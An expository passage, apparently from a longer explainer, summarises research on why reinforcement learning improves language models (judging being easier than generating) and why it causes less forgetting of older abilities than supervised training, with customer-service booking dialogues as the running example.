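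Swamy and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one. In their account, the data are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that would score well under such a model. If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, so they tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, reinforcement learning gained about one point at most. It gained nothing when the reward measured how well a summary matched the words of a reference summary, which a reward model could compute only by knowing the reference.

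Bookings probably have a large gap of this kind, since comparing a database with a request is much easier than conducting the conversation. Swamy and colleagues expect larger gains in tasks that need longer planning but did not test such tasks. Gains from reinforcement learning are also less puzzling for bookings, because the database check adds new information about every practice conversation, whereas the reward model in their study only reused old judgements.

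### Keeping what the model already knew

Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on its own output also helps preserve its older abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot controller on picking up objects. GRPO without a KL penalty could perform about as well as supervised training on the new task, and it damaged older abilities much less.

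The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. In a small experiment, a network was trained to label images of even digits with any even digit, and images of odd digits with any odd digit. Supervised training pushed it towards one arbitrarily chosen correct label, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, so the network could keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So forgetting depends more on where the training examples come from than on the algorithm.

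Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the fully successful policy closest to its starting point. Dialogue training can move a model much further, as happened with the negotiator that had only five distinct replies. Where the theorem holds, staying close to the starting policy helps preserve old abilities but makes new ones harder to discover. If a customer-service model never asks for consent before it changes a booking, a few demonstrations from a teacher may be worthwhile even if they cause some forgetting.
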